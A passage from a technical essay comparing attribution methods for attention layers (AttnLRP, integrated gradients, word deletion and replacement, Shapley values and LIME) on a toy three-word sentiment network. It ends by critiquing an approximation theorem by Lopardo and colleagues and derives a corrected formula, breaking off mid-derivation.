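Later work on LRP has mostly kept the LayerNorm rule and argued about the attention rule. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, objected that constant attention weights leave the queries and keys with no relevance at all, which they say makes the explanation less faithful. Their method uses two new rules. When the network multiplies two quantities, each receives half of the relevance of the product. And the softmax passes relevance back to the scores through a linear approximation:

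R(s_t) = s_t (R(α_t) − α_t Σ R(α))

The approximation leaves a remainder, which the paper assigns to a "bias" that belongs to no word. Its justification is that a softmax returns equal shares even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs.

In the three-word example, the output of 2 is the sum of the products 1.0, −0.2 and 1.2. Half of each product goes to the word's value and half to its attention weight, so the three attention weights hold 0.5, −0.1 and 0.6, or 1.0 in total. The softmax rule then assigns 0, −0.21 and 0.33 to the scores. These amounts add up to 0.12, and the bias absorbs the remaining 0.88. Adding the value halves to the scores' amounts gives the words 0.50, −0.31 and 0.93.

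These are half the Gradient×Input scores. The same holds for any review in the one-layer network if we treat the query as a constant, because the rules reduce to ½ α_t u_t + ½ α_t s_t (u_t − f). AttnLRP therefore ranks the words in the same order as Gradient×Input. It also has the same defect, because a shift of c = −4 again makes the score for "superb" negative.

The two methods can still behave differently in a transformer, where AttnLRP also has rules for LayerNorm and the feedforward layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers, including that of Ali and colleagues, had special rules only inside the attention blocks. Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by removing words from IMDB reviews, either least relevant first or most relevant first, and measuring the area between the two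 curves. On LLaMa 2-7b, Gradient×Input scored 0.12, the method of Ali and colleagues 1.72 and AttnLRP 2.50.

It is less clear how much of that improvement comes from the softmax rule. Achtibat and colleagues describe Flan-T5-XL as using only standard attention layers. On a question-answering task with that model, the two LRP methods put the most relevance on a correct token in 91% and 94% of cases. The figures were 50% and 96% with Mixtral 8x7b, which has further softmax and multiplication steps outside attention. The new rules seem to matter most in parts of a network that the one-layer model doesn't have.

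*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticised both of the new rules. The half-and-half rule can give different attributions for the same function, depending on the order in which a program multiplies the factors. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the three factors receive 6, 6 and 12 if the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first.

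They also compared LRP scores with the change in output when they masked a single word, using the 12-layer model BERT. On SST, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 with constant attention weights. On IMDB, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. When they removed words in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST and slightly worse on IMDB. The evidence against the softmax rule is therefore strong in the single-word masking test on SST, but weak in the other comparisons.

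Several newer methods have gone back to constant attention weights. *RelP* (2025) uses the rule of Ali and colleagues to find which internal components of a language model carry out a task. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), DAVE (2026) also holds both the attention weights and the LayerNorm statistics fixed. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared constant attention weights with AttnLRP's softmax rule in image models. Constant weights retained 0.82 of the relevance, while the softmax rule retained 0.29. *HiLRP* therefore uses constant weights, though it reports that the softmax rule was better at locating the object in the picture on one standard model.

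Strict conservation can make relevances numerically unstable. Some earlier LRP variants forced the softmax step to conserve relevance, either by spreading the remainder evenly over the scores or by copying each weight's relevance to its score. The next step of the backward pass divides by each score, so a score near zero can produce very large relevances. In one example from Achtibat and colleagues, the relevances ranged from −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, compared with −4 to 4 for AttnLRP and for the method of Ali and colleagues.

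*Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that when a transformer adds position vectors to its word embeddings, LRP loses conservation if one discards the relevance of the positions. The one-layer network adds position vectors in this way, so each u_t has a part from the word and a part from the position, and the terms α_t u_t sum to f only if both parts are included. The sum must also include the padding tokens, since they receive attention. A heatmap that shows only the words may therefore not sum to the prediction, even when the attribution method satisfies conservation.

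### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, also makes the scores add up, but it keeps the score route and needs no special rules. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two embeddings.

Let λ run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, and let Δs_t and Δu_t be the total changes in a word's score and output value. Both quantities change at a constant rate along the line, because they are linear in the embedding. Putting the gradient formula into the definition gives

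IG_t = ∫₀¹ α_t(λ) [Δu_t + Δs_t (u_t(λ) − f(λ))] dλ

At any point on the line, these integrands, summed over all the words, equal the rate at which f changes with λ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of this rate is f at the real input minus f at the baseline, so conservation holds.

In the example, a natural baseline is a review of three placeholders, each with embedding (0, 0) and an output of 0. At the start of the line, each word has a third of the attention, and the integrands are 0.67, −0.33 and 1.33, which sum to 1.67. At the end, they are the Gradient×Input scores, which sum to 2.24. The averages over the whole line are about 0.86, −0.51 and 1.64, which sum to 2 apart from rounding. Gradient×Input is the same method with the gradient evaluated only at the end of the line. Programs replace the integral with a finite sum, so conservation is only approximate in practice.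 With the 20 steps that Achtibat and colleagues used, the attributions here would sum to about 2.01.

Integrated gradients also solves the problem of the arbitrary shift, but only if the baseline is a real token. Adding the same vector to every embedding then shifts the baseline along with the words, so Δs_t and the attributions don't change. If the baseline is the zero vector, it does not shift, and the problem returns. The table gives the results for the placeholder baseline, a zero baseline after a shift of c = −4, and a different placeholder with a score of 0 but an output value of 2.

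| Word | Placeholder (0, 0) | Zero vector, c = −4 | Placeholder (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| slow | −0.51 | 0.89 | −1.03 |
| superb | 1.64 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Sum before rounding | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

All three columns satisfy conservation. The middle one is clearly wrong, because it makes "slow" the most favourable word in the review. The right-hand column is less clearly wrong. A review of three such placeholders already has an output of 2, so there is no difference to explain, and "good", whose output value is also 2, contributes almost nothing. Whether "good" should get 0.86 or 0.03 depends on how one chooses to represent an absent word. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists other baselines in use, including the average input, samples from the training data and a paraphrase of the sentence, as well as methods that replace the straight line with a curve.

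In text, the straight line also passes through points that don't correspond to words. The embedding halfway between the placeholder and "slow", (0.35, −0.5), belongs to no word in the example, and a trained network may behave strangely at points where it has never had an input. Results on large models are mixed. On LLaMa 2-7b with IMDB reviews, Achtibat and colleagues measured a score of 1.23 for integrated gradients, ten times that of Gradient×Input but below both LRP methods. With Flan-T5-XL, integrated gradients put the most relevance on a correct token in only 10% of cases, against 60% for Gradient×Input. In BERT, You and colleagues found correlations of −0.05 on SST and 0.00 on IMDB between integrated gradients and the effect of masking single words.

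## What do methods that remove words measure?

You et al. tested gradient methods against the change in BERT's output when they masked a single word. Perturbation methods use such changes as the explanation. They need only the network's outputs on edited texts. The arbitrary shift that could reverse the Gradient×Input scores never changes those outputs, so it doesn't affect perturbation methods.

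Unlike gradients, methods that remove words require a choice about how to represent the text without a word. Deletion takes the word out of the softmax, so the remaining words share all the attention. Replacement puts a placeholder where the word was, and the placeholder receives attention too.

### Deleting one word

Let Z be the sum of all the g (the G of the gradient derivation). The sum of all the g_t u_t is then Zf. Deleting word t takes g_t u_t out of that sum and g_t out of Z, so the new output is (Zf − g_t u_t) / (Z − g_t). Subtracting this from f gives the effect of the word:

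f − (f without t) = g_t (u_t − f) / (Z − g_t) = α_t (u_t − f) / (1 − α_t)

A positive effect means that the word was raising the output. In the three-word example:

- good: 0.5 × 0 / 0.5 = 0
- slow: 0.2 × (−3) / 0.8 = −0.75
- superb: 0.3 × 2 / 0.7 = 0.86

Removing "slow" raises the output by 0.75, from 2 to 22 / 8 = 2.75. Removing "good" leaves it at 10 / 5 = 2, even though "good" had half of the attention. The output doesn't change because the value of "good" is 2, the same as the weighted average of the other two words.

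The effect also equals α_t times the difference between the word's output value and the average output value of the other words. For "slow", this is 0.2 × (−1 − 2.75). With several heads, the effect is the average of the effects for each head.

Engineers now use this formula to save memory in language models, a purpose unrelated to explanation. A language model stores the keys and values of the tokens it has processed, and this cache can take more memory than the model's weights. In Phi-3-mini, for example, the weights take roughly 7 GB and the cache for 128,000 tokens takes about 48 GB (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026, *DropKV*). To save memory, a program has to discard the tokens that matter least, and many earlier programs discarded those with the lowest attention. *CAOTE* (Goel, Park and colleagues, 2025) objects that attention weights leave out the values, and proves that deleting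 token j moves a head's output by α_j / (1 − α_j) times the distance between the token's value and that output. *PeekKV* (2026) derives the same result. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) interprets it to mean that a token matters only if it gets a fair amount of attention and its value differs from the current output.

H2O, an existing method based on accumulated attention, improved by more than 30% on a set of long-document tasks when Goel and colleagues added the values to its criterion. This is decent evidence that attention alone is a poor guide to the effect of deletion in large models. In these models, however, the formula is exact only for the output of one head, and later layers can amplify or cancel the change in that output.

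Deletion effects are not additive. Zhang and colleagues show that the effect of deleting a set of words is the sum of their terms α_t (u_t − f), divided by the attention that remains. For "slow" and "superb" together, this is (−0.6 + 0.6) / 0.5 = 0. Deleting both leaves only "good", and the output is still 2, even though deleting either word alone changes it.

Because of such interactions, finding the best set of tokens to discard is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is known. Zhang and colleagues instead rank the tokens by their individual effects. They prove that this ranking comes within a constant factor of the best choice if the attention weights are small and the tokens push the output in broadly similar directions. The example doesn't meet the second condition, because "slow" and "superb" push in opposite directions.

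### Putting a placeholder in the gap

For replacement, let g_h and u_h belong to the placeholder. The new output is (Zf − g_t u_t + g_h u_h) / (Z − g_t + g_h), and the effect of the word becomes

[g_t (u_t − f) − g_h (u_h − f)] / (Z − g_t + g_h)

The example's placeholder has g_h = 1 and u_h = 0:

- good: (0 + 2) / 6 = 0.33
- slow: (−6 + 2) / 9 = −0.44
- superb: (6 + 2) / 8 = 1.00

"Good" now has an effect, but the term for the word itself is still zero. Replacing "good" lowers the output only because the placeholder's value of 0 is below the average of 2.

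If g_h shrinks to zero, the placeholder gets no attention and the formula turns into the one for deletion. Other placeholders give quite different answers:

| Word | Deletion | g_h = 1, u_h = 0 | g_h = 1, u_h = 2 | g_h = 10, u_h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| slow | −0.75 | −0.44 | −0.67 | 0.78 |
| superb | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.53 |

In the last column, "slow" looks like a favourable word because replacing it with the placeholder pulls the output towards zero, as the placeholder receives so much attention. With an output value of 0, any placeholder with g_h above 3 has this effect. Yet ordinary reviews don't contain the placeholder, so the networks behind these columns all classify any given ordinary review the same way.

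An output value of 0 therefore doesn't make a placeholder neutral, because its effect also depends on its score and on the review it appears in. Lopardo and colleagues, whose version of LIME replaces words with the UNK token, recommend choosing the replacement's embedding carefully. But no single embedding can reproduce deletion in every review unless its g is close to zero.

Cutting the word out of the text does not always avoid the problem. In the padded network of Lopardo and colleagues, shortening a review by one word adds a filler token, which also receives attention. The words after the deleted one move up one place and get different position vectors. True deletion needs an attention mask that sets the word's score to minus infinity.

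### Texts outside the training data

A network learns from texts that rarely have words missing, so its output on a text with missing words may be more or less accidental. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, tried to identify why this is a problem for explanations.

Hase and colleagues object that removing words doesn't measure what readers expect. Readers expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data about a word, but when the removal produces unfamiliar input, the output also depends on the random starting values of the parameters and on other training choices. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned. An earlier version of the complaint was that one can't tell whether the output fell because information disappeared or because the text was strange.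 They think this misses the point, because for one particular trained model, replacing the word is clearly what changed the output.

Their example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a MASK token always produces the same input, a single MASK, which never appeared in that training. Every explanation therefore compares the word with a number that the sentiment data did not influence. The same happens in the one-layer network. For a one-word review, the replacement formula reduces to u_t − u_h, and if the training texts never contained the placeholder, u_h is whatever value the training procedure left it with.

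To see how much the method of removal matters, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa models on two text classification datasets. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and compared the models' accuracy under five methods:

- an attention mask that hides the removed tokens
- the MASK token
- cutting the tokens out of the text
- setting their embeddings to zero
- averaging the prediction over plausible substitutes, which a second model supplies

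The attention mask and the MASK token did best, beating the third-best method by up to 5.5 points. With BERT on SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than MASK tokens. Averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

That last result is hard to reconcile with a theoretical argument by Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020). In *Explaining by Removing*, they maintain that averaging over the missing features, given the ones that remain, is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

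The two findings can both be right. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the altered text is to the model. But a fluent substitute word can be familiar and still point to the wrong class, so low accuracy doesn't prove that the text was unfamiliar. Averaging over substitutes also changes what the attribution means. Suppose the gap in "good, ___, superb" is equally likely to contain "slow" or a second "good". The average output is then 2.23, and the effect of "slow" is only −0.23, because the average includes the output for "slow" itself.

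Hase and colleagues propose showing the model texts with missing words during training. This improved accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods, but lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports a similar result. After ordinary fine-tuning, models did worse on fully masked texts than a rule that always guesses the most common class. Fine-tuning with masked words fixed this without loss of performance, though it took about twice as many passes through the data.

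A model trained to fill in masked words learns to treat the mask as missing information, so *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask as the baseline for integrated gradients. The paper notes that models trained to predict the next word have no equivalent, since zero embeddings and padding never stood for missing information during their training.

Retraining isn't an option when the model belongs to somebody else. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, instead fit a linear correction to the model's outputs so that its predictions on texts with gaps better match those on the intact texts. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with medical questions, replacing words with the string UNKWORDS, and also on medical images and tables. The correction consistently reduced how much removals pushed predictions towards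 certain classes. Their evidence that it also improves LIME explanations comes from brain scans, not text.

For the one-layer network, the simplest form of this correction would achieve little. The network has one output, so the correction replaces f with af + b. The constant b cancels when we compare two outputs, and a multiplies every attribution by the same factor. If a is positive and "slow" looked favourable before, it still does. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each fraction of words removed, which could change the ranking.

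The objection also applies to many of the tests researchers use to grade explanations, including the activation test of Ali and colleagues, which starts from a text containing only UNK tokens. Hase and colleagues found that explanations often scored much worse on models trained on texts with gaps, apparently because an ordinary model is easier to push to extreme confidence with texts unlike those it was trained on.

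### From single words to sets

Removing one word at a time misses the joint effects of words. If a review consists of "superb" twice, deleting either copy leaves the output at 4, so each copy gets an effect of zero, even though only these two words could explain the high score. This is a reason to look at larger sets of words.

Covert and colleagues describe 26 explanation methods in terms of three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to study, and how to turn the results into one number per feature. A method can remove features one by one, average over many combinations, or fit a simple model to the results. With three words there are only eight combinations, so we can list everything that such methods could ever learn about the example. With replacement by the placeholder (0, 0), the outputs are:

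| Words kept | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| good | 1.429 |
| slow | −0.5 |
| superb | 2.4 |
| good, slow | 1 |
| good, superb | 2.444 |
| slow, superb | 1.667 |
| all | 2 |

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper on cooperative games. For a three-word input, the calculation starts with a placeholder in each position and restores the words one at a time. A word's Shapley value is the change in the output when that word is restored, averaged over all six possible orders.

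"Good" comes first in two of the orders and raises the output by 1.429. In one order it comes second, after "slow", and adds 1.5. In another it comes second, after "superb", and adds only 0.044. In the remaining two it comes last and adds 0.333. The average over the six orders is 0.84. The same calculation gives −0.51 for "slow" and 1.66 for "superb".

The three values sum to 2, because in every order the contributions add up to the difference between the full review and the three placeholders. The effects of single replacements sum to 0.89. The Shapley value for "good" is also much larger than its single-replacement effect of 0.33. Most of that value comes from texts in which "good" has little competition. Those texts are mostly placeholders, so the objection of Hase and colleagues applies more strongly to them than to the removal of a single word.

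According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the definition of an absent feature is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. The Shapley calculation needs the attention layer's output with every word absent. If absent words are deleted, that output is undefined, because there is nothing left to average and the formula gives 0 / 0. If we define it as 0, the Shapley values are 0.82, −1.06 and 2.24, and "slow" has twice the effect that it has with the placeholder.

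Removing features one at a time takes one model run per feature, plus one, according to *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026). Exact Shapley values need a run for every combination of features, which is more than a million runs for 20 words. That paper uses KernelSHAP, which obtains Shapley values by weighted linear regression, and caps the number of combinations at 512, so the values are exact for up to nine features.

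### How LIME works on text

LIME also fits a linear model to the outputs on altered texts, but it chooses and weights those texts differently. Mardaoui and Garreau set out the procedure for a text with d distinct words:

1. Draw a number s between 1 and d, each with equal probability.
2. Draw s of the words at random and remove every occurrence of them. If "good" appears ten times, all ten go.
3. Run the model on the altered text, and record its output and a list of ones and zeros that shows which words remain.
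4. Weight the result by how close that list is to a list of all ones, using the cosine distance.
5. After many repetitions (5,000 by default), fit a linear model that predicts the output from the ones and zeros. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The cosine distance here is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. With s of d words missing, it comes to 1 − √(1 − s/d), whichever words they are. The weight is

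exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

where ν is the bandwidth, with a default of 0.25. A small bandwidth makes LIME concentrate on texts with few words missing. With an infinite bandwidth, every sample counts the same.

The fit in step 5 is a ridge regression, which minimises the weighted squared errors plus a penalty on large coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau leave the penalty out of their analysis because, they argue, the default is negligible with 5,000 samples and a few dozen distinct words. They treat removal as deletion, whereas Lopardo and colleagues replace the words with UNK. The calculation below uses the example's placeholder.

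For three words we don't need to sample, because there are only seven altered texts. Each value of s has probability 1/3. There are three ways to remove one word and three ways to remove two, so each of those six texts has probability 1/9. The text with all three words removed has probability 1/3.

Ordinary least squares with these probabilities gives LIME's infinite-bandwidth limit. The exact solution in the supplement of Mardaoui and Garreau simplifies for d = 3 to

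β_j = 4.5 E[z_j f] − 1.5 E[f]

Here z_j is 1 if word j remains and 0 if it is removed, and E denotes the average over the altered texts. The average output E[f] is 0.938. For "good", E[z_j f] is (1.429 + 1 + 2.444) / 9 = 0.541, so its coefficient is 2.436 − 1.407 = 1.03. The coefficients for "slow" and "superb" are −0.32 and 1.85.

Each of these coefficients is the Shapley value plus 0.185. This match depends on the text having three words. In that case, KernelSHAP and LIME each give equal weight to the six texts with one or two words missing, and only those texts determine the differences between the coefficients. With four words, LIME gives a text with one word missing 1.5 times the weight of a text with two missing, and KernelSHAP gives it twice the weight.

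The extra 0.185 arises because KernelSHAP forces the linear model to match the output exactly for the full text and the empty text, while LIME doesn't. LIME never samples the full review, because s is at least 1 in its sampling scheme. Its fitted model has an intercept of 0.09 and predicts 0.09 + 1.03 − 0.32 + 1.85, or about 2.64, for the full review, whereas the true output is 2.

Because its samples omit the full text, LIME can also give a nonzero coefficient to a word that the model ignores. Consider a model that returns 1 if a text contains both "good" and "superb", and 0 otherwise. The only altered text that contains both of these words is the one without "slow", so across the samples the output is higher on average when "slow" is absent. At infinite bandwidth, LIME gives "slow" a coefficient of −1/6, although the word has no influence on the model and its Shapley value is 0.

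Mardaoui and Garreau say they could not prove that LIME for text gives unused words a weight of zero, although a related proof exists for LIME on tabular data. This example shows that no general proof is possible. Mardaoui and Garreau do show that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/d when the bandwidth is large, so it should rarely matter in a review of normal length.

### What the theory guarantees

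Two runs of LIME on the same review give slightly different coefficients because the samples differ. Mardaoui and Garreau's main theorem is that the coefficients converge in probability to a fixed vector as the number of samples grows. They prove this for models that take weighted word counts as input, but the convergence argument relies only on the output being bounded, which is also true of an attention layer.

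The number of samples the theorem requires grows with d⁹ and with exp(10/ν²). With the constants from the supplement, 30 distinct words, the default bandwidth and outputs no larger than 1, an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 6 × 10⁹⁵ samples. In the authors' experiments on restaurant reviews, 5,000 samples were enough for a close match with the predicted limits, though the coefficients varied wildly with 50. The bound shows that a limit exists, but it's useless for deciding how many samples to draw, and the authors suspect that it is too pessimistic.

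LIME's limit coefficients are linear in the model, so the limit explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of their separate explanations. For the multi-head network, one can therefore explain each head separately and average the results. The explanation of a single head is still not simple, because the softmax inside it is nonlinear in the words.

Mardaoui and Garreau also give an approximate formula for long texts and large bandwidths:

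β_j ≈ 3 × (average output when word j remains − mean of that average over all the words)

A word gets a high coefficient if the texts that still contain it have higher outputs than the texts that contain a typical other word. Lopardo and colleagues start from this formula to derive LIME's coefficients for an attention layer.

The formula isn't meant for three-word reviews. In the example, the average output is 1.62 when "good" remains, 0.72 when "slow" remains and 2.17 when "superb" remains, with a mean of 1.51. The formula then gives coefficients of 0.36, −2.35 and 1.99, far from the exact values of 1.03, −0.32 and 1.85. Its coefficients sum to zero for any model. The error in each coefficient is of order 1/d, which is small for a long review, but the errors can add up to a substantial total over all the words. The formula is therefore suited to comparing words, not to checking whether the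 coefficients account for the whole output.

The bandwidth is a more practical worry. At the default of 0.25, the weights in the example are 0.76 for a text with one word missing, 0.24 with two missing and 0.0003 with all three missing. The text of placeholders, which made up a third of the evidence at infinite bandwidth, now hardly counts. Ignoring the ridge penalty, the results are:

| Method | good | slow | superb | Prediction for the full review |
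|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.84 | −0.51 | 1.66 | 2.00 |
| LIME, infinite bandwidth | 1.03 | −0.32 | 1.85 | 2.64 |
| LIME, default bandwidth | 0.70 | −0.35 | 1.44 | 2.30 |

The ranking and the signs stay the same here, but they can change. In one of the reviews that Mardaoui and Garreau examined, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, although the model, the review and the method of removal were the same. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they find the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

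*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys variants of LIME that draw different samples or replace the linear model with another kind of model, such as a decision tree. One variant, s-LIME, weights all its samples equally. Another, AttentionLIME, uses the model's attention weights to narrow down which texts to try. This may save computation, but it would make AttentionLIME a poor choice for testing whether attention weights are a good explanation, because its results would depend on those weights.

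## Does LIME follow a simple formula on an attention layer?

For a text of three words, we could list every altered version and solve for LIME's coefficients by hand. A review of 100 distinct words has more than 10³⁰ altered versions, so a formula for LIME has to be approximate. Lopardo and colleagues give one in Theorem 5.1, the most difficult result in their paper.

The formula is short and easy to interpret, but it is wrong even in the limit for which it was derived, as two small networks show.

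### The theorem

For one head, the theorem puts LIME's coefficient for word j at about

β_j ≈ (3/2) W_ℓ (α_j v_j − α_{h,j} v_{h,j})

or, in output values, (3/2)(α_j u_j − α_{h,j} u_{h,j}). As before, h marks the placeholder, and α_{h,j} is the attention that a placeholder at the position of word j would get if every other position held a placeholder too. With several heads, one averages the expression over the heads.

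In this network, the placeholder has the same embedding as the padding tokens that fill out a short review. Replacing a word therefore turns its position into padding, and replacing every word leaves 256 positions of padding.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- All the words in the review are distinct.
- The review is much shorter than the number of positions. Its length is T = T_max^ε for some ε between 0 and 1, so with 256 positions and ε = 1/2 it has 16 words.
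- The value vectors are bounded, and every g lies between two fixed positive constants.

It also describes LIME's limit for many samples, a large bandwidth and a negligible ridge penalty.

The paper gives the approximation error as O(T_max^((2−ε)∨3/2)), where ∨ means the larger of the two numbers. This must be a misprint, because the positive exponent would allow errors in the thousands with 256 positions, while an attention weight is around 1/256. The errors in the proof are of order T_max^(ε−2) and T_max^(−3/2), so the printed exponent is missing its minus signs. Each number needs its own, because a single minus sign in front of the whole exponent would select the smaller error instead of the larger. The theorem is true as printed, but its bound is too loose to be informative about the coefficients.

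### How the proof works

The proof starts from Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for LIME's weights on long texts. A word's weight is three times the difference between the average output over the texts that keep the word and the mean of such averages over all the words. Since the output is a sum over positions of attention times value, one can compute the difference for each position and add the results.

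The attention weight at a position in an altered text is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both random. The average of such a fraction can differ from the average numerator divided by the average denominator, but the two are close if the denominator is large and doesn't vary much. The softmax denominator is a sum of T_max positive terms, and Lopardo and colleagues prove that its variance grows no faster than the number of terms. This lets them replace the average fraction with the ratio of the averages, with an error of order T_max^(−3/2) at each position.

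Next, suppose LIME removes s of the d words. In the texts that keep word j, its position always contributes g_j u_j to the numerator. In the texts that keep some other word, word j is missing with probability s/(d − 1), and then its position contributes g_h u_h. The gap between the two cases is therefore

s/(d − 1) × (g_j u_j − g_h u_h) / (sum of all g)

The proof averages s/(d − 1) with equal weight on every value of s and gets 1/2, which the factor of three turns into 3/2. The proof treats the contribution of every other position as zero, which leaves the formula in the theorem.

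Assuming that all words are distinct keeps the denominator steady. LIME removes every occurrence of a word together, so heavy repetition can make the denominator change sharply. Lopardo and colleagues conjecture that moderate repetition does no harm. They also note that LIME has a setting that treats each occurrence as a separate word, which makes the assumption hold automatically. LIME's documentation recommends this setting for models that use word positions, as their model does.

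### The test on film reviews

Lopardo and colleagues compared the formula with the official LIME program at its default settings, using their six-head network and the IMDB reviews. They call the match very good in a figure showing five runs of LIME on a negative review of 99 tokens. Over the whole test set, the L2 distance between the predicted and actual coefficients averaged 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.219.

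The figure of 0.808 is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the typical length of LIME's own coefficient vector for comparison. The error would be about 0.08 per word if it were spread evenly over 99 words, but very large if it were concentrated on one, since the axis runs only from −1.5 to 1 in the version of the figure in their January 2025 slides, which shows ten words of the review. The paper also doesn't report how well the formula would do with a multiplier other than 3/2. A formula that was 50% too large could still put the crosses in the right order and on the correct side of zero.

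### Two networks with known coefficients

We can avoid these difficulties by choosing networks for which LIME's coefficients are known exactly. Mardaoui and Garreau prove two facts that hold at every bandwidth, ignoring the ridge penalty. If a model always returns the same number, LIME gives every word a coefficient of 0. If a model returns 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word a coefficient of 0.

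Because LIME's coefficients are also linear in the model, if a model adds a fixed amount to its output for each word present, LIME returns exactly those amounts. Any method that fits a linear model should do at least this. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) pairs surrogates (the simple models that explanation methods fit) with the kinds of model they suit, and lists linear surrogates next to linear and logistic regression. An attention layer is not usually linear in the presence of words, but we can choose one that is.

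Both networks below have one head, 256 positions and parameters that don't depend on position. Each is applied to a review of 16 distinct words. Both cases satisfy every assumption of the theorem, with ε = 1/2.

In the plus-minus network, every word and every placeholder has g = 1, so attention is uniform and each position gets 1/256. Eight of the words have an output value of 1, the other eight have −1, and the placeholder has 0. Each word that is present therefore adds 1/256 or −1/256 to the output, whatever else is in the text. LIME's coefficients are these same values, ±1/256, or about ±0.0039. The theorem gives ±1.5/256, or about ±0.0059.

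**The constant network.** Every word and every placeholder has an output value of 1. Eight of the words have g = 3, and everything else has g = 1. Since f is a weighted average of ones, it is always 1, and every coefficient is 0. For the theorem's prediction we need the two attention weights. The g values sum to 8 × 3 + 248 = 272, so a word with g = 3 has an attention weight of 3/272. A placeholder among placeholders has 1/256. The predicted coefficient is

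1.5 × (3/272 − 1/256) = 1.5 × (0.01103 − 0.00391) = 0.0107

That is almost three times the size of the true coefficients in the plus-minus network, even though these words have no effect. The eight words with g = 1 get −0.0003.

The error term can't explain these results. In the plus-minus network, the prediction is 1.5 times the true coefficient for any number of positions. The gap, 0.5/T_max, shrinks at the same rate as the coefficient, but the theorem, with its minus signs restored, requires the gap to shrink faster.

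### Where the proof goes wrong

The factor of 3/2 comes from using the wrong probabilities for s. LIME draws s uniformly, but the proof needs the distribution of s among the texts that keep word j. That distribution favors small s, because LIME is more likely to keep a given word when it removes few words. In the three-word review, LIME keeps "good" two thirds of the time when s = 1, one third of the time when s = 2, and never when s = 3. Among the texts that keep "good", s = 1 is therefore twice as common as s = 2.

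In general, the probability of s given that word j survives is 2(d − s) / (d(d − 1)). The supplement to Mardaoui and Garreau gives this formula, and Garreau co-wrote both papers. Under it, the average of s/(d − 1) is (d + 1) / (3(d − 1)), which tends to 1/3 for long reviews instead of 1/2. The multiplier disappears because three times 1/3 is 1.

The constant network exposes a separate mistake, the claim that the other positions contribute nothing. Replacing a word that has g = 3 in the full review lowers the sum of the g from 272 to 270. The attention weight at that word's position falls from 3/272 to 1/270, a loss of 0.0073. The weight at each other position with g = 1 rises from 1/272 to 1/270, a gain of only 0.000027. This gain is smaller than the error the proof allows at each position, which is of order 256^(−3/2), or about 0.00024, but the 255 other positions together gain exactly the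 0.0073 that the word's own position lost.

The error accounting has the same problem for every network. An error of order T_max^(−3/2) at each of T_max positions can add up to order T_max^(−1/2). With 256 positions that is 1/16, sixteen times the 1/256 that the theorem is meant to determine.

Lopardo and colleagues also write the starting formula as an equality, although Mardaoui and Garreau state it only up to an error of order 1/d, which for 16 words is again around 1/16. Suppose all 16 words in the plus-minus network have an output value of 1. The true coefficients are then 1/256 each. The average output is the same whichever word we require the text to keep, so the starting formula, taken as an equality, gives every word a coefficient of 0. The theorem gives 1.5/256 instead because its proof drops a small negative contribution from the position of every other word, each one sixteenth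 the size of the main term. Those contributions are an artefact of the starting formula, so in this case dropping them compensates for the error in the formula. Changing the probabilities of s is therefore not enough to repair the proof.

None of this seems to have led to a published correction. The January 2025 slides still have the factor of 3/2, now with an approximation sign and no error term. Neither the paper's proceedings page nor the code repository's introduction mentions an erratum.

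### A corrected formula

There is a more direct derivation that doesn't use the starting formula at all. As in the single-word case, write the output as Zf / Z, where Z is the sum of all the g in the full review. Suppose LIME replaces a set S of words. The numerator then falls by

A = sum over S of (g_t u_t − g_h u_h)

and the denominator falls by

B = sum over S of (g_t − g_h)

The new output is (Zf − A) / (Z − B). Subtracting it from f gives

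f − (new output) = (A − fB) / (Z − B)

and the numerator of this fraction is a sum with one term per removed word:

A − fB = sum over S of [g_t (u_t − f) − g_h (u_h − f)]

So far everything is exact, for any attention head and any set of words. The removed words interact only through B in the denominator. Under the theorem's assumptions, B is at most a constant times T, while Z is at least a constant times T_max, so for a short review in a long window we can replace Z − B by Z. Each removed word then takes a fixed amount off the output, regardless of which other words are missing. In other words, the network is almost linear in the presence of words, and LIME returns the fixed amounts:

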